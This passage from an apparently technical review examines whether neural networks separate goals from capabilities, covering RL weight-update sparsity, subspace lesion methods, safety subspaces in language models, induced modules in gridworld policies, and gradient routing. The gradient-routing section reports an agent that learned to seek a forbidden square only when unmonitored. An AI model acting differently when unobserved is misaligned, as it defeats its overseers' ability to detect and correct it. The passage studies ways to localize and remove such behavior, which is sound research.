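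The masks also removed few weights, about 13% in MiniGrid and 33% in the underwater task, so many of the shared weights may not be necessary for navigation. The full underwater network learned a fairly poor policy that performed similarly on every target. Liu and colleagues measured reward, which depends on both competence and selection, so their results do not show that the target-specific weights affect only selection. The agent received its target as an input, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether training would separate a fixed goal from navigation.

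### Weights that reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can also define a subnetwork by comparing a network's weights before and after further training. Language models allow this comparison at a large scale. A company first trains a model to predict text, often trains it on example answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make it favor answers that earn a high reward. At this last stage, the model is a policy that observes the text so far and chooses the next token. If the model already has most of its skills before reinforcement learning, the weights that reinforcement learning changes might seem a good place to look for its goal.

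Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left 6% to 15% unchanged.

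They then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change. The resulting models did as well as the originals or better on the tests, and every weight was within 0.0001 of its original value. The subnetworks were also fairly consistent between runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% expected by chance.

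The changed weights were spread over almost all of the model's weight matrices, with a similar proportion changed in each, so they did not form a compact module. The change to each matrix also had nearly full rank, meaning it was not confined to a few directions.

The sparsity of the updates seems to have depended mainly on how closely the training data matched what the model already produced. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while one reinforcement-learning method, applied to unfamiliar data, left only about 7% unchanged. Removing a penalty for moving away from the original model had almost no effect on sparsity. Sparse updates are therefore not specific to reinforcement learning, let alone to a change of goal.

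### How number precision hides small changes

Later work disputed how many of these weights had really stayed unchanged. The models in the study stored their weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that the smallest change that can register is roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, so rounding would erase a change of 0.000001.

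Many systems keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up, and convert it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. *AuroraRL* (2026) compared consecutive copies of an 8-billion-weight model in both formats. Of the weights that changed in the 32-bit copy, only 1.27% also changed in bfloat16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found a similar gap in a 30-billion-weight model under five training setups and concluded that the conversion caused the sparsity.

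These measurements compare single steps or consecutive copies, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after an entire training run. Small steps can add up to a visible change if the system keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Training entirely in 32-bit numbers is the more direct test. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did this and the sparsity disappeared. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), the study that traced the sparsity to bfloat16 reported identical performance in 32-bit training but gave no figures.

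The fixed threshold was another problem because it can miss a visible change in a very small weight. Mukherjee and colleagues found that lowering the threshold to 0.00000001 reduced the share of weights counted as unchanged from 81% to 52% in one model, but in another the share stayed at about 68%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure suited to bfloat16 and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

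These findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning often changes weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, and bfloat16 rounds many of those changes away. The weights that appear to change may therefore be partly those small enough for a tiny update to register. This could also explain some of the overlap between runs, since they started from the same model and so had the same small weights.

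### Why a small change is not a separate goal

The number of changed weights is not enough to tell whether a model has gained a new goal or a new skill. A small set of changed weights could hold a new goal, like the swapped values of g₁ and g₂ in the earlier example, but a few changes elsewhere could also improve an agent's route-finding. Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse updates both in models trained on human preferences and in models trained to solve mathematics problems, where much of the improvement was presumably in capability. Training left 81% of the weights unchanged in one of these models and 77% in another.

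The survival of old skills does not show that the changed weights are a goal component either. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did, even when both reached the same performance on the new task. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting better than the number of changed weights, which was not a consistent predictor. A small classifier trained by supervised fine-tuning on labels that minimized this shift forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

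Restoring all the changed weights to their old values would not settle the question, because this recreates the old model whatever the changes did. An experimenter would need to find a subset of those weights that, when restored, brings back the old preference while keeping any new skills. Policies retrained from one goal to another would suit this test better than most language models, because the same skills can serve both goals.

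## Separating functions by directions instead of units

Weight masks can separate two computations only if the computations use different weights. Another approach is to look for different directions in activation space, which can separate two functions even when they share every unit, as with the sum and difference units described earlier. In a policy, two such units might carry g + n and g − n, where g is a goal variable, such as the bearing of the target, and n is a navigation variable, such as the bearing of the nearest gap in a wall. Removing either unit would damage both functions, but removing the direction (1, 1) would remove only g.

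Here the directions for g and n are at right angles, so rotating the activation space separates them. Suppose instead that the first unit carries g + n and the second carries only n, and later layers compute g by subtraction. Removing a direction leaves n unchanged only if that direction is (1, 0), and leaves g unchanged only if it is (1, 1)/√2. These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation gives two selective lesions. A map that also stretches the space can separate g and n, with new coordinates z₁ = h₁ − h₂ = g and z₂ = h₂ = n. Setting z₁ to zero and mapping back gives (n, n), which removes g and preserves n.

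### Three kinds of transformation

Saha and colleagues search for separations like these in trained networks. They multiply the list h of a layer's D activations by a D × D matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The parts z_A and z_B are for two functions of interest, and the residual z_res holds everything else. Q can be one of three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units. If it works, separate groups of units serve the two functions.
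- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, preserving all lengths and angles.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space. A limit on its condition number, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest, prevents extreme distortion.

Each kind includes the ones above it, so the most restricted kind that works indicates how the network arranges its functions.

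For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues record activations during two tasks and train Q together with two linear readouts, one for performing task A from z_A alone and one for performing task B from z_B alone. For permutations, gradient steps cannot move from one permutation to another, so the search uses a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then takes the nearest permutation. For rotations, it adjusts a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S and computes Q = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. For invertible maps, it starts from the learned rotation and adds a penalty for a high condition number.

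To lesion z_A, Saha and colleagues apply Q, set the coordinates of z_A to zero, apply Q⁻¹ and let the network continue from the altered state. They repeat this at every time step and measure accuracy on 500 new trials of each task. The training objective does not directly reward selective damage, but they check a rough measure of it every 100 rounds of training and keep the version of Q that scores best, which favors high scores to some extent.

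### The double dissociation index

The double dissociation index (DDI) compares the intended damage with the collateral damage:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

Here s₁ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 after the lesion meant for task 1, and c₁ is the drop on task 1 after the lesion meant for task 2. s₂ and c₂ are the corresponding drops on task 2. The index is positive only if the smaller of s₁ and s₂ exceeds the larger of c₁ and c₂.

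One of the experiments used networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and color, and a context signal that specifies which to report. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on each. Lesioning the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on color, while lesioning the color subspace reduced it to 55.8% on color and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. For these averages, subtracting the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended drop gives a DDI of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing is right half the time, so lesions that reduced each function to guessing and spared the other would score only about 0.37.

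### Networks that learn many cognitive tasks

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues, in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained each recurrent network on 20 tasks and found that the units formed clusters. Saha and colleagues trained similar networks of 256 units on 11 tasks, using softplus and tanh units. Softplus units apply ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, while tanh units output values between −1 and 1.

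They mainly compared two tasks with no obvious steps in common. In Anti, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. For each unit, they computed

(V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B),

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the unit's activity across trials of each task. The value is 1 or −1 for a unit that varies in only one task. In softplus networks, 74% of units had an absolute value above 0.5, compared with 30% in tanh networks. According to Saha and colleagues, this kind of result had led Yang and colleagues to conclude that tanh networks lack modular structure.

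The lesions gave the following values of the DDI:

| How the network was divided | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation of units | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response is correct if it falls within a tenth of a circle on either side of the target, so a random direction is right 20% of the time. The intact networks scored above 95%, so reducing each task to guessing while sparing the other would give a DDI of at least 0.75. The softplus networks come close to this. The tanh networks separate less completely, but a search limited to units would have missed nearly all of their separation. In softplus networks, the invertible map scored slightly below the rotation even though every rotation is an invertible map, so small differences in the table mean little. Saha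 and colleagues do not state how many networks these values come from.

The shape of the activation function probably explains part of the difference. A softplus unit responds very differently to positive and negative sums, so rotating the activations of a softplus network would disrupt its computation. Tanh is almost linear near zero, which makes a rotated arrangement easier to maintain. Constraints on weights may have a similar effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues built networks in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all positive or all negative (*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2026). These networks had more modular weights than unconstrained ones on a set of 20 cognitive tasks.

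### Computations that several tasks share

Two tasks can also use the same parts. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks trained on up to 15 tasks. They found patterns of activity, which they call dynamical motifs, that carry out a particular computation and recur in different tasks. One is a ring of stable states that stores a remembered direction.

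One network was trained to respond in either the remembered direction or the opposite one, depending on an input that indicated the task. While the stimulus was present, this input determined which of two states the network moved toward. The network then used the same ring for both tasks. Much larger networks also shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units did not explain the sharing.

This resembles a policy that selects a target in one part and uses the same skills to reach any target. However, the network received its task as an input, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the result may not hold for a fixed goal.

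When activations had to be positive, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and lesioning a cluster impaired particular computations. Saha and colleagues credit Driscoll and colleagues with the idea that tanh networks have functional structure "not aligned to unit axes". The DDI of 0.47 supports this idea.

### When a rotation is not enough

In the motion and color experiment, Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks and gave each function between 2 and 50 dimensions. Permutations and rotations gave a DDI near zero at every size. Invertible maps reached 0.277 with 15 dimensions per function and improved little beyond 20. The separation in these networks therefore resembles the example in which one unit carries g + n and the other carries n.

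Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted each variable. The directions for motion and color explained 77% and 76% of the variance and were almost at right angles. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the network did not depend on either direction.

The context signal is the closest thing to a goal in this task because it determines which evidence the network should use. A single direction predicted the signal almost perfectly, but removing that direction had equally little effect, possibly because the network receives the signal again at every time step. A direction that predicts a policy's target could likewise have no effect on where the agent goes.

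### Images and language

Saha and colleagues also studied published image and language models, but without lesions. For images, they trained Q on pairs that shared either content or artistic style. They tested it on 100 photographs rendered in 100 styles by finding the 99 nearest neighbors of each picture within each subspace.

In the image model Swin-Base, neighbors with the same style were 16.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace when Q was an invertible map, 7.2 times when it was a rotation, and 1.1 times when it was a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other image models showed the same pattern, but ResNets separated style poorly. In three language models, rotations and invertible maps also separated sentence structure from meaning much better than permutations did.

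These tests measure what information each subspace contains, not whether the model uses it. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and testing whether the model can still judge texture but no longer recognize objects.

### Can the transformation create the modules?

Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can fit an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing. Linear maps are much more restricted, but a 256 × 256 matrix still has 65,536 adjustable numbers. Saha and colleagues therefore ran several controls.

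The learned maps for the ten motion and color networks had an average DDI of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by the same factors as the learned map, but along random directions, averaged 0.0009 across 100 maps per network. Maps trained after shuffling the correct answers for motion and color averaged 0.010 across five maps per network. Flexibility alone therefore does not produce the dissociation, and neither does training a map on arbitrary answers.

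The method also failed where the tasks overlapped. When DM1 was compared with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, which needs the same judgment plus memory, the best DDI for any linear map was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. When DM1 was compared with a task that adds an irrelevant stimulus and a cue to ignore it, the best values were 0.048 and 0.002, respectively.

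Shuffling the image labels removed the separation between style and content. The method also could not separate an image's exact content from the digit it depicted, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit.

These controls don't show whether training created the separation in the image models. An untrained network might partly separate content and style because the pictures differ in these two ways. Comparing trained and untrained networks, using the correct labels for both, would test this.

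Some learned maps for images had condition numbers of around 10,000. This is another concern because such maps can greatly magnify directions along which activity hardly varies. Saha and colleagues found separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so separation does not seem to require extreme stretching.

### What remains outside the two subspaces

The DDI does not account for the residual. In the motion and color networks, lesioning the residual reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 72.4% on motion and 72.0% on color. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains or supports information that the two functions share, or that duplicates information elsewhere. A high DDI therefore shows that the network has two separable parts, but the network may also contain a large amount of shared computation.

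This affects how to use the method on policies. Suppose a policy can reach red or blue objects, and we train z_A to be sufficient for reaching red objects and z_B for blue. Both tasks require navigation, so the two subspaces will compete for the same directions. The failures with overlapping tasks suggest that the DDI could then be close to zero even if the policy represents its target separately.

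A better approach would be to train z_A to identify the current target and z_B to describe the walls and openings, then measure selection and competence after each lesion. Lesioning z_A should reduce selection, and lesioning z_B should reduce competence. Any navigation skill that z_B does not capture would remain in the residual, so an experimenter should lesion the residual too.

This approach needs a target that changes between episodes, because a readout can predict a fixed target without using z_A. For a fixed target, an experimenter could search directly for a subspace whose removal reduces selection but not competence, and compare the result with random maps.

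### Double dissociation without modularity

Even a strong double dissociation may not come from separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged the assumption that it does, using a network that reads words. According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network maps the letters of 40 words to their meanings and the meanings to sounds, and a group of clean-up units corrects meanings that are partly wrong.

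Lesioning the connections from the letters to the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while lesioning the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. In this network, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones and relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Both sets of connections helped to process both kinds of word, so neither was a module for one kind.

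The two patients who inspired the model are an example of such a case. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. Assuming both could once read every word, the intended drops are 0.64 and 0.87, and the collateral drops are 0.45 and 0.33. The DDI is 0.64 − 0.45 = 0.19, which is positive even though both abilities were heavily damaged in both patients.

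Saha and colleagues could reply that selective damage of this kind is what they mean by functional modularity. On this definition Plaut's network is modular to some degree, and the dispute is partly about terminology. Bullinaria likewise argues that the disagreement over Plaut's result is about whether to call the two damaged locations modules. The reply works, but it means that a positive DDI shows only that an experimenter can disrupt two functions selectively, not that each has its own encapsulated mechanism.

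They could also point out that the collateral drops in the motion and color networks were about a tenth the size of the intended ones, which is much closer to complete separation than the patients' scores were.

The DDI also excludes a common false positive that Bullinaria calls a resource artifact. When two tasks depend on the same resource, mild damage might affect task 1 more while severe damage affects task 2 more, which can look like a double dissociation. But if losing more of the resource never improves either task, severe damage hurts task 1 at least as much as mild damage does. The collateral drop on task 1 is then at least as large as the intended one, so the DDI is zero.

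Small networks can also produce misleading dissociations because removing a single unit may change the output drastically. Bullinaria found that these dissociations disappeared in larger networks, but this sometimes required tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task.

Chater concludes that double dissociations cannot be a general method for discovering modules, although they can still rule out theories that fail to reproduce them.

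As in Plaut's network, a policy might use all the same layers to choose a target and to find a route, but depend on them to different degrees for each. One lesion would then mainly impair target choice, and another would mainly impair route-finding. Retargeting is a stronger test than lesioning in this case, because the agent must reach a new target with its old skills.

### Safe and useful behavior in language models

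The division between goal and capability has a rough parallel in language models, where safety training aims to change what a model will do while keeping it useful. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace specific to safe behavior in five models from the Llama and Qwen families.

They began with weights, finding the directions in which training for safe behavior had changed each model most. Later changes to the weights had larger effects along these directions than along random ones, but this was true both for changes that affected safety and for changes that improved performance on mathematics problems. Any change along these directions seemed to affect the model strongly, and they found no subset of the directions that separated safety from usefulness.

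They then compared activations for three sets of 5,000 prompts, one of ordinary mathematics prompts and two of harmful prompts. For each set they found the directions that contained most of the activity, and measured the overlap between sets on a scale from 0 to 1. All pairs of sets overlapped more than random subspaces would. If harmful prompts used a distinctive subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set, but they did not always do so.

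Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models. Their evidence is weaker for activations than for weights, because the activation test measured overlap without ablating anything. If two sets of prompts share 49 of their 50 main directions, their overlap is 0.98, even if the remaining direction determines how the model responds. A direction with little activity might not appear among the main ones. Saha and colleagues' method could find such a direction, because it searches for subspaces that are sufficient for a function instead of those with the most activity.

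Safe behavior is also only partly like a goal. A model has to recognize a harmful request before refusing it, and a model with different aims could use that same skill. Some overlap between safety and general ability would therefore be likely even in a model that kept its goals separate from its capabilities.

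## Modules in gridworld policies trained with a connection penalty

Ordinary training rarely produces clear modules in a network's weights, but researchers can change the training to produce them and then examine what each one does. *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) does this with reinforcement-learning policies by penalizing long connections. A fuller version, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, covers three small gridworlds. In one, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys, so we can compare the modules with a boundary between goals and capabilities.

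### Where the penalty comes from

The idea of penalizing connections came from biology. Longer nerve fibers take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether selection for less wiring makes networks modular. They evolved small networks that received eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns appeared in both the left and the right half. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favored networks with a lower connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

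After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost had a modularity score Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The best division into two groups separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without it. The goal was fixed in these runs, whereas Kashtan and Alon's circuits had become modular only when the goal kept changing. When the task changed to reporting a pattern in either half, the modular networks typically solved it in 3 generations, and the others in 65.

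A connection penalty can also produce modularity that the task does not require. Clune and colleagues tested networks on a task with no separate parts, which was to report whether any four of eight pixels were on. Networks with the penalty were still more modular than those without it, although less modular than on the task with two halves.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the idea to gradient training. Units in an artificial network normally have no position, so they gave each unit one and added a penalty to the training objective:

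λ Σ d|w|.

The sum covers every connection, w is the connection's weight, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step pushes a weight toward zero in proportion to its connection's length, so a long connection remains only if it is useful. Because a unit may still be far from the units it needs to connect to, the method periodically swaps units within a layer, along with all their connections, when this reduces the penalty. A swap does not change what the network computes.

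When Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas that used different inputs, it split into two unconnected parts. But parts with separate connections don't always perform separate functions. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules that all contributed to the same answer, which Liu and colleagues compare to voting. Removing any one module reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

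### Policies that avoid balls and find keys

Soligo and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 32 units using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. In the first task, the agent has to avoid three moving balls on a flat grid. The second is the task with two keys, where an input indicates which key is the target. The third extends the first to a three-dimensional grid. The observations are symbolic, so the network receives information about the objects as numbers instead of as a picture.

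This penalty also multiplies a connection's length by a measure of its weight, but it uses a logarithm of the weight's size. The logarithm rises more slowly as the weight grows, so the penalty favors one strong connection over several weak ones with the same total weight. As in the earlier method, units move within their layers during training to shorten the connections. Later stages prune the network and train it further.

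As the penalty became stronger, the policies split into structurally independent modules. At the strengths where modules emerged, the policies lost 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% of their return (the reward the agent collects in an episode) in the three tasks. The separation itself may not have caused these losses, because the penalty also leaves the network with fewer connections.

### Why ordinary clustering misses the modules

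People can often see the modules in a drawing of a small, sparse network's connections, but this becomes subjective in larger or denser networks. The obvious automatic method is the Louvain algorithm, which moves units between groups, and then merges groups, whenever this raises the modularity score Q. In these policies, the groups it found covered too few layers.

A likely cause is that Q's definition of chance includes some weight between every pair of units, but in a layered network only units in adjacent layers can be connected. A module that covers every layer contains many pairs that cannot be connected, and each of them lowers the module's score.

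Suppose a policy with two hidden layers consists of two equal modules with no connections between them. The connections between the hidden layers have 20% of the total weight, and those into the first hidden layer and out of the second have 40% each. Grouping the units by module puts all the weight inside groups, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q is 0.5. Splitting each module between the hidden layers lowers the share inside groups to 80% and the expected share to 25%, so Q rises to 0.55. An algorithm that maximizes Q would therefore choose the four half-modules over the two real modules.

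*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends the algorithm to search for modules with high isolation and high correlation alignment. A module is isolated if little of its connection weight leads to other modules. In the notation used earlier for n-cut, a simple way to express this for a group X is

1 − W(X, rest)/vol(X).

By this formula, each whole module in the example scores 1, and each half-module scores 0.8. But, as with n-cut, a single group containing the entire network gets the best possible score, so isolation alone cannot determine how many modules there are.

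Correlation alignment supplies the missing constraint. It compares the modules with a second grouping of the same units, based on how strongly their activations are correlated. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the two groupings agree. Suppose that N units form modules of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, and activation clusters of sizes f₁, f₂ and so on. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of units that are in both module i and cluster j, and let C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of pairs among n units. The standard formula is

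ARI = [Σᵢⱼ C(nᵢⱼ, 2) − E] / [½(S + F) − E],

where S = Σᵢ C(sᵢ, 2), F = Σⱼ C(fⱼ, 2) and E = SF/C(N, 2).

The first sum counts the pairs of units that both groupings keep together. S counts the pairs that share a module, F counts the pairs that share an activation cluster, and E is the number of pairs that both groupings would be expected to keep together by chance. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and averages 0 for random groupings of the same sizes.

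For example, suppose the modules are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and the activation clusters are {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Both groupings keep 4 pairs together, S is 6, F is 7, and there are 15 pairs in total. E is therefore 42/15 = 2.8, and the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Without the correction for chance, the agreement would be about 0.67, because the two groupings treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike. Putting the whole network in one group gives an ARI of 0 whenever there is more than one activation cluster, so correlation alignment gives a low score to this division, which isolation cannot rule out.

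The two criteria are not independent evidence of a module, because units that receive the same inputs tend to have correlated activations.

### Disabling and negating a module

The modules appeared to control movement along different axes. To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled individual modules by setting all of their weights to a large negative number before running the agent. Disabling one module reduced movement along its axis by 83% in one network and by 95% in another. In a network trained with a weaker penalty, the reductions were 91% and 42%, so control of the axes was less cleanly divided. The values in the paper's tables are within two percentage points of these.

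Besides removing information, this intervention's large negative weights can lower the scores of the actions that a module controls, so the agent avoids them. The drop in movement therefore mainly confirms which actions belong to which module. Better evidence of separation comes from the other axes, where *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* reports no increase in failures. An agent without its left/right module could still avoid the balls by moving up and down.

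The harm to performance depended greatly on the type of intervention. In one test, the intact agent succeeded in about 97% of episodes. Disabling a module reduced this to 90%, while negating the module's weights reduced it to less than 1%. A disabled module mostly stops the agent from moving along one axis, while a negated module still produces movement but probably sends the agent the wrong way. Negation shows that the module can ruin performance, but disabling it is a better guide to how much the agent needs it.

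The project page also describes an early test on Pong, where each player moves a paddle along a single axis. The policy formed only one module, which is consistent with modules dividing by axis, but this was a single run without the later pruning and training stages.

### The boundary in the two-key task

Applying the test to Soligo and colleagues' results requires interpretation, because they were not looking for a goal/capability boundary. The modules closely resemble parts H and V of the invented maze agent discussed earlier, so the division between them separates two parts of the agent's capability.

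Both modules receive the goal signal, the input that identifies the target key in this task, at every penalty strength, so it crosses the boundary between them. Training with the penalty did not produce a separate module that selects the key for the rest of the network.

The geometry of the task makes this understandable. Suppose the keys are at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and let g be 1 if the first key is the target and 0 if the second is. The agent's destination has the coordinates

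X = gx₁ + (1 − g)x₂ and Y = gy₁ + (1 − g)y₂.

If nothing is in the way, the choice between left and right depends on X and the agent's horizontal position, and the choice between up and down depends on Y and its vertical position. Only g is needed for both. Two unconnected modules can therefore do the entire task if each receives g. Separating the choice of key from movement would require cutting the connections that carry X and Y, so an algorithm that looks for isolated modules is unlikely to divide the network there.

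A goal/capability boundary could still exist inside each module. If the coordinates run from 0 to 10, two ReLU units are enough to select the right one:

X = relu(x₁ − 10(1 − g)) + relu(x₂ − 10g).

When g is 1, the first unit outputs x₁ and the second outputs 0. When g is 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂. The next layer could then compare X with the agent's position. In such a policy, each module's first hidden layer would select the key and its second would compute the direction. The detection method would group these layers together because they are strongly connected, so it would not reveal the boundary between them.

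An experimenter could test whether each module selects the target key separately by giving only one of them the wrong key identity. If they do select separately, and the target is at (2, 7) and the other key at (8, 3), giving the left/right module the wrong identity should send the agent toward (8, 7), where there is no key. Giving both modules the wrong identity should send it to the other key. Changing activations in the first hidden layer instead of the input could then show whether the selection happens there.

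In the published results, an episode counts as a failure if the agent either reaches the wrong key or runs out of steps. This does not separate the agent's ability to reach a key from its choice of key, so we cannot tell whether an agent with a disabled module still prefers the correct key when it manages to reach one.

### How far the result applies

The agent in the two-key task receives its target as an input rather than learning a preference for one key. If the first key had always been the target, the left/right module would need only x₁ and the up/down module only y₁, so the preference would consist of the coordinates that each module had learned to use. Changing the goal would then require changing both modules. Dividing the network by axis would therefore make a fixed goal harder to find, because the goal would be spread over two modules and merged with the weights for movement.

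This argument assumes that a policy with a fixed goal would also divide by axis, but ordinary policies may not divide at all. Soligo and colleagues induced their modules with a penalty that most training does not use, so their results are evidence about where a policy divides when training favors short, sparse connections. Such a penalty can also make a network look more modular than its task requires, as happened with the task that had no separate parts.

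The form of the observations also affects how easily a network can separate the axes. Separate inputs for horizontal and vertical position already provide most of that division. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that which weights a network shared depended more on the locations of inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations. In a policy that receives images, an object's appearance at one pixel gives information about both coordinates, so early layers would probably serve both axes. Walls would also make the axes harder to separate, because the agent may have to move up before it can move left.

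Soligo and colleagues argue that explaining a policy by its modules should remain manageable in more complex systems. Their policies have only 64 hidden units, which is too few to test this. A larger policy could have a separate part that chooses the target, and redundant copies of the same skill.

### Choosing in advance what each part learns

A connection penalty encourages modules to form, but training determines what each module learns. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead let the experimenter decide what each part of a network will learn. Gradient training calculates how each weight should change by passing a signal backward from the output. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the training example. A part of the network learns nothing from an example if its mask is 0 and learns as usual if its mask is 1. The mask does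 not affect the forward calculation, so all the parts can still contribute to the output.

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with two randomly placed squares, Diamond and Ghost. They wanted the agent to reach Diamond and avoid Ghost, but information about which square it had reached was available for training only if that square was monitored. Each square had the same chance of being monitored in each episode. The agent could see which squares were monitored, so it could learn to behave differently when they weren't.

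An agent with ordinary training did learn to go to Ghost whenever Ghost was unmonitored and closer than Diamond. Its reward was −1 for reaching a monitored Ghost and 1 for reaching any other square, including an unmonitored Ghost.

The agent with gradient routing received a reward of 1 for reaching either square. Its policy contained two small networks, called experts, and a gate. Both experts and the gate received the whole observation. If the experts' outputs are e_D and e_G, the policy combined them as

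h = Γe_D + (1 − Γ)e_G,

where the gate sets Γ between 0 and 1. A final layer turned h into scores for the four possible moves. When the agent reached a monitored Diamond, only the Diamond expert learned from the episode, and an additional term trained the gate to rely on it. A monitored Ghost had the corresponding effect on the Ghost expert. When the square was unmonitored, both experts and the gate learned in the usual way.

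After training, Cloud and colleagues set Γ to 1, which removed the Ghost expert's contribution. The agent then headed for Diamond, even if neither square was monitored. This worked to some extent even when each square had only a 1% chance of being monitored. At 5%, the agent did about as well as agents trained by two comparison methods with six times as much monitoring. Those methods were the ordinary training just described and training that discarded every episode that ended at an unmonitored square.

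Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with so few labels to an effect they call absorption. Labeled episodes first make one expert useful for reaching Diamond. That expert then also helps in similar unlabeled episodes, so training pushes the other expert less toward learning the same behavior. Routing alone was not enough. With the gate fixed at 0.5, the experts specialized somewhat at first, but on average this specialization faded during training. The gate without routing did not produce reliable specialization either.

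Removing the Ghost expert removed the agent's attraction to Ghost but did not teach it to avoid Ghost. Cloud and colleagues found that the agent almost never headed for Ghost but would walk onto that square if it lay on the shortest path to Diamond. With a 10% chance of monitoring, its best return was about 0.2 below that of an agent trained on fewer episodes that were all correctly labelled.

Each expert receives the whole observation and can learn both to favor its square and to find the way there, so the split between the experts does not separate goals from capabilities. Removing the Ghost expert may remove both a preference and a set of navigation skills, as in a policy that has learned navigation separately for each target. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024), one of the researchers, describes the experts as "two shards", a term that suits parts that each drive their own behavior.

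The gate is more like a separate goal component, because changing Γ changes which square the agent heads for while leaving both experts intact. But unlike a component that passes a destination to a general route-finder, the gate can choose only between behaviors the experts have already learned, so it could not send the agent to a third object.

Cloud and colleagues draw a similar distinction between capability and disposition. They define a capability as processing that is necessary for a behavior, such as detecting a red tile and computing the shortest path to it. A disposition is other processing that determines what the agent does, such as receiving the paths to a red tile and a blue tile and outputting moves along the red one. They suspect that dispositions are easier to localize, because wanted and unwanted behaviors often depend on the same capabilities.

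Removing a disposition can also leave the remaining parts to control the agent in situations that they rarely handled during training. The Diamond expert coped with this in a 5 × 5 grid, but Cloud and colleagues do not expect that the remaining parts will always cope. More training could help the agent adapt, but it could also change the disposition again.

Their experiment shows that a policy can learn two competing behaviors in parts assigned in advance, and that an experimenter can then use those parts to control the policy. The experiment is weaker evidence that the method would work in larger systems. A later plan, *selective modularity a research agenda*, recommends reducing uncertainty about gradient routing itself before investing heavily in more speculative uses.

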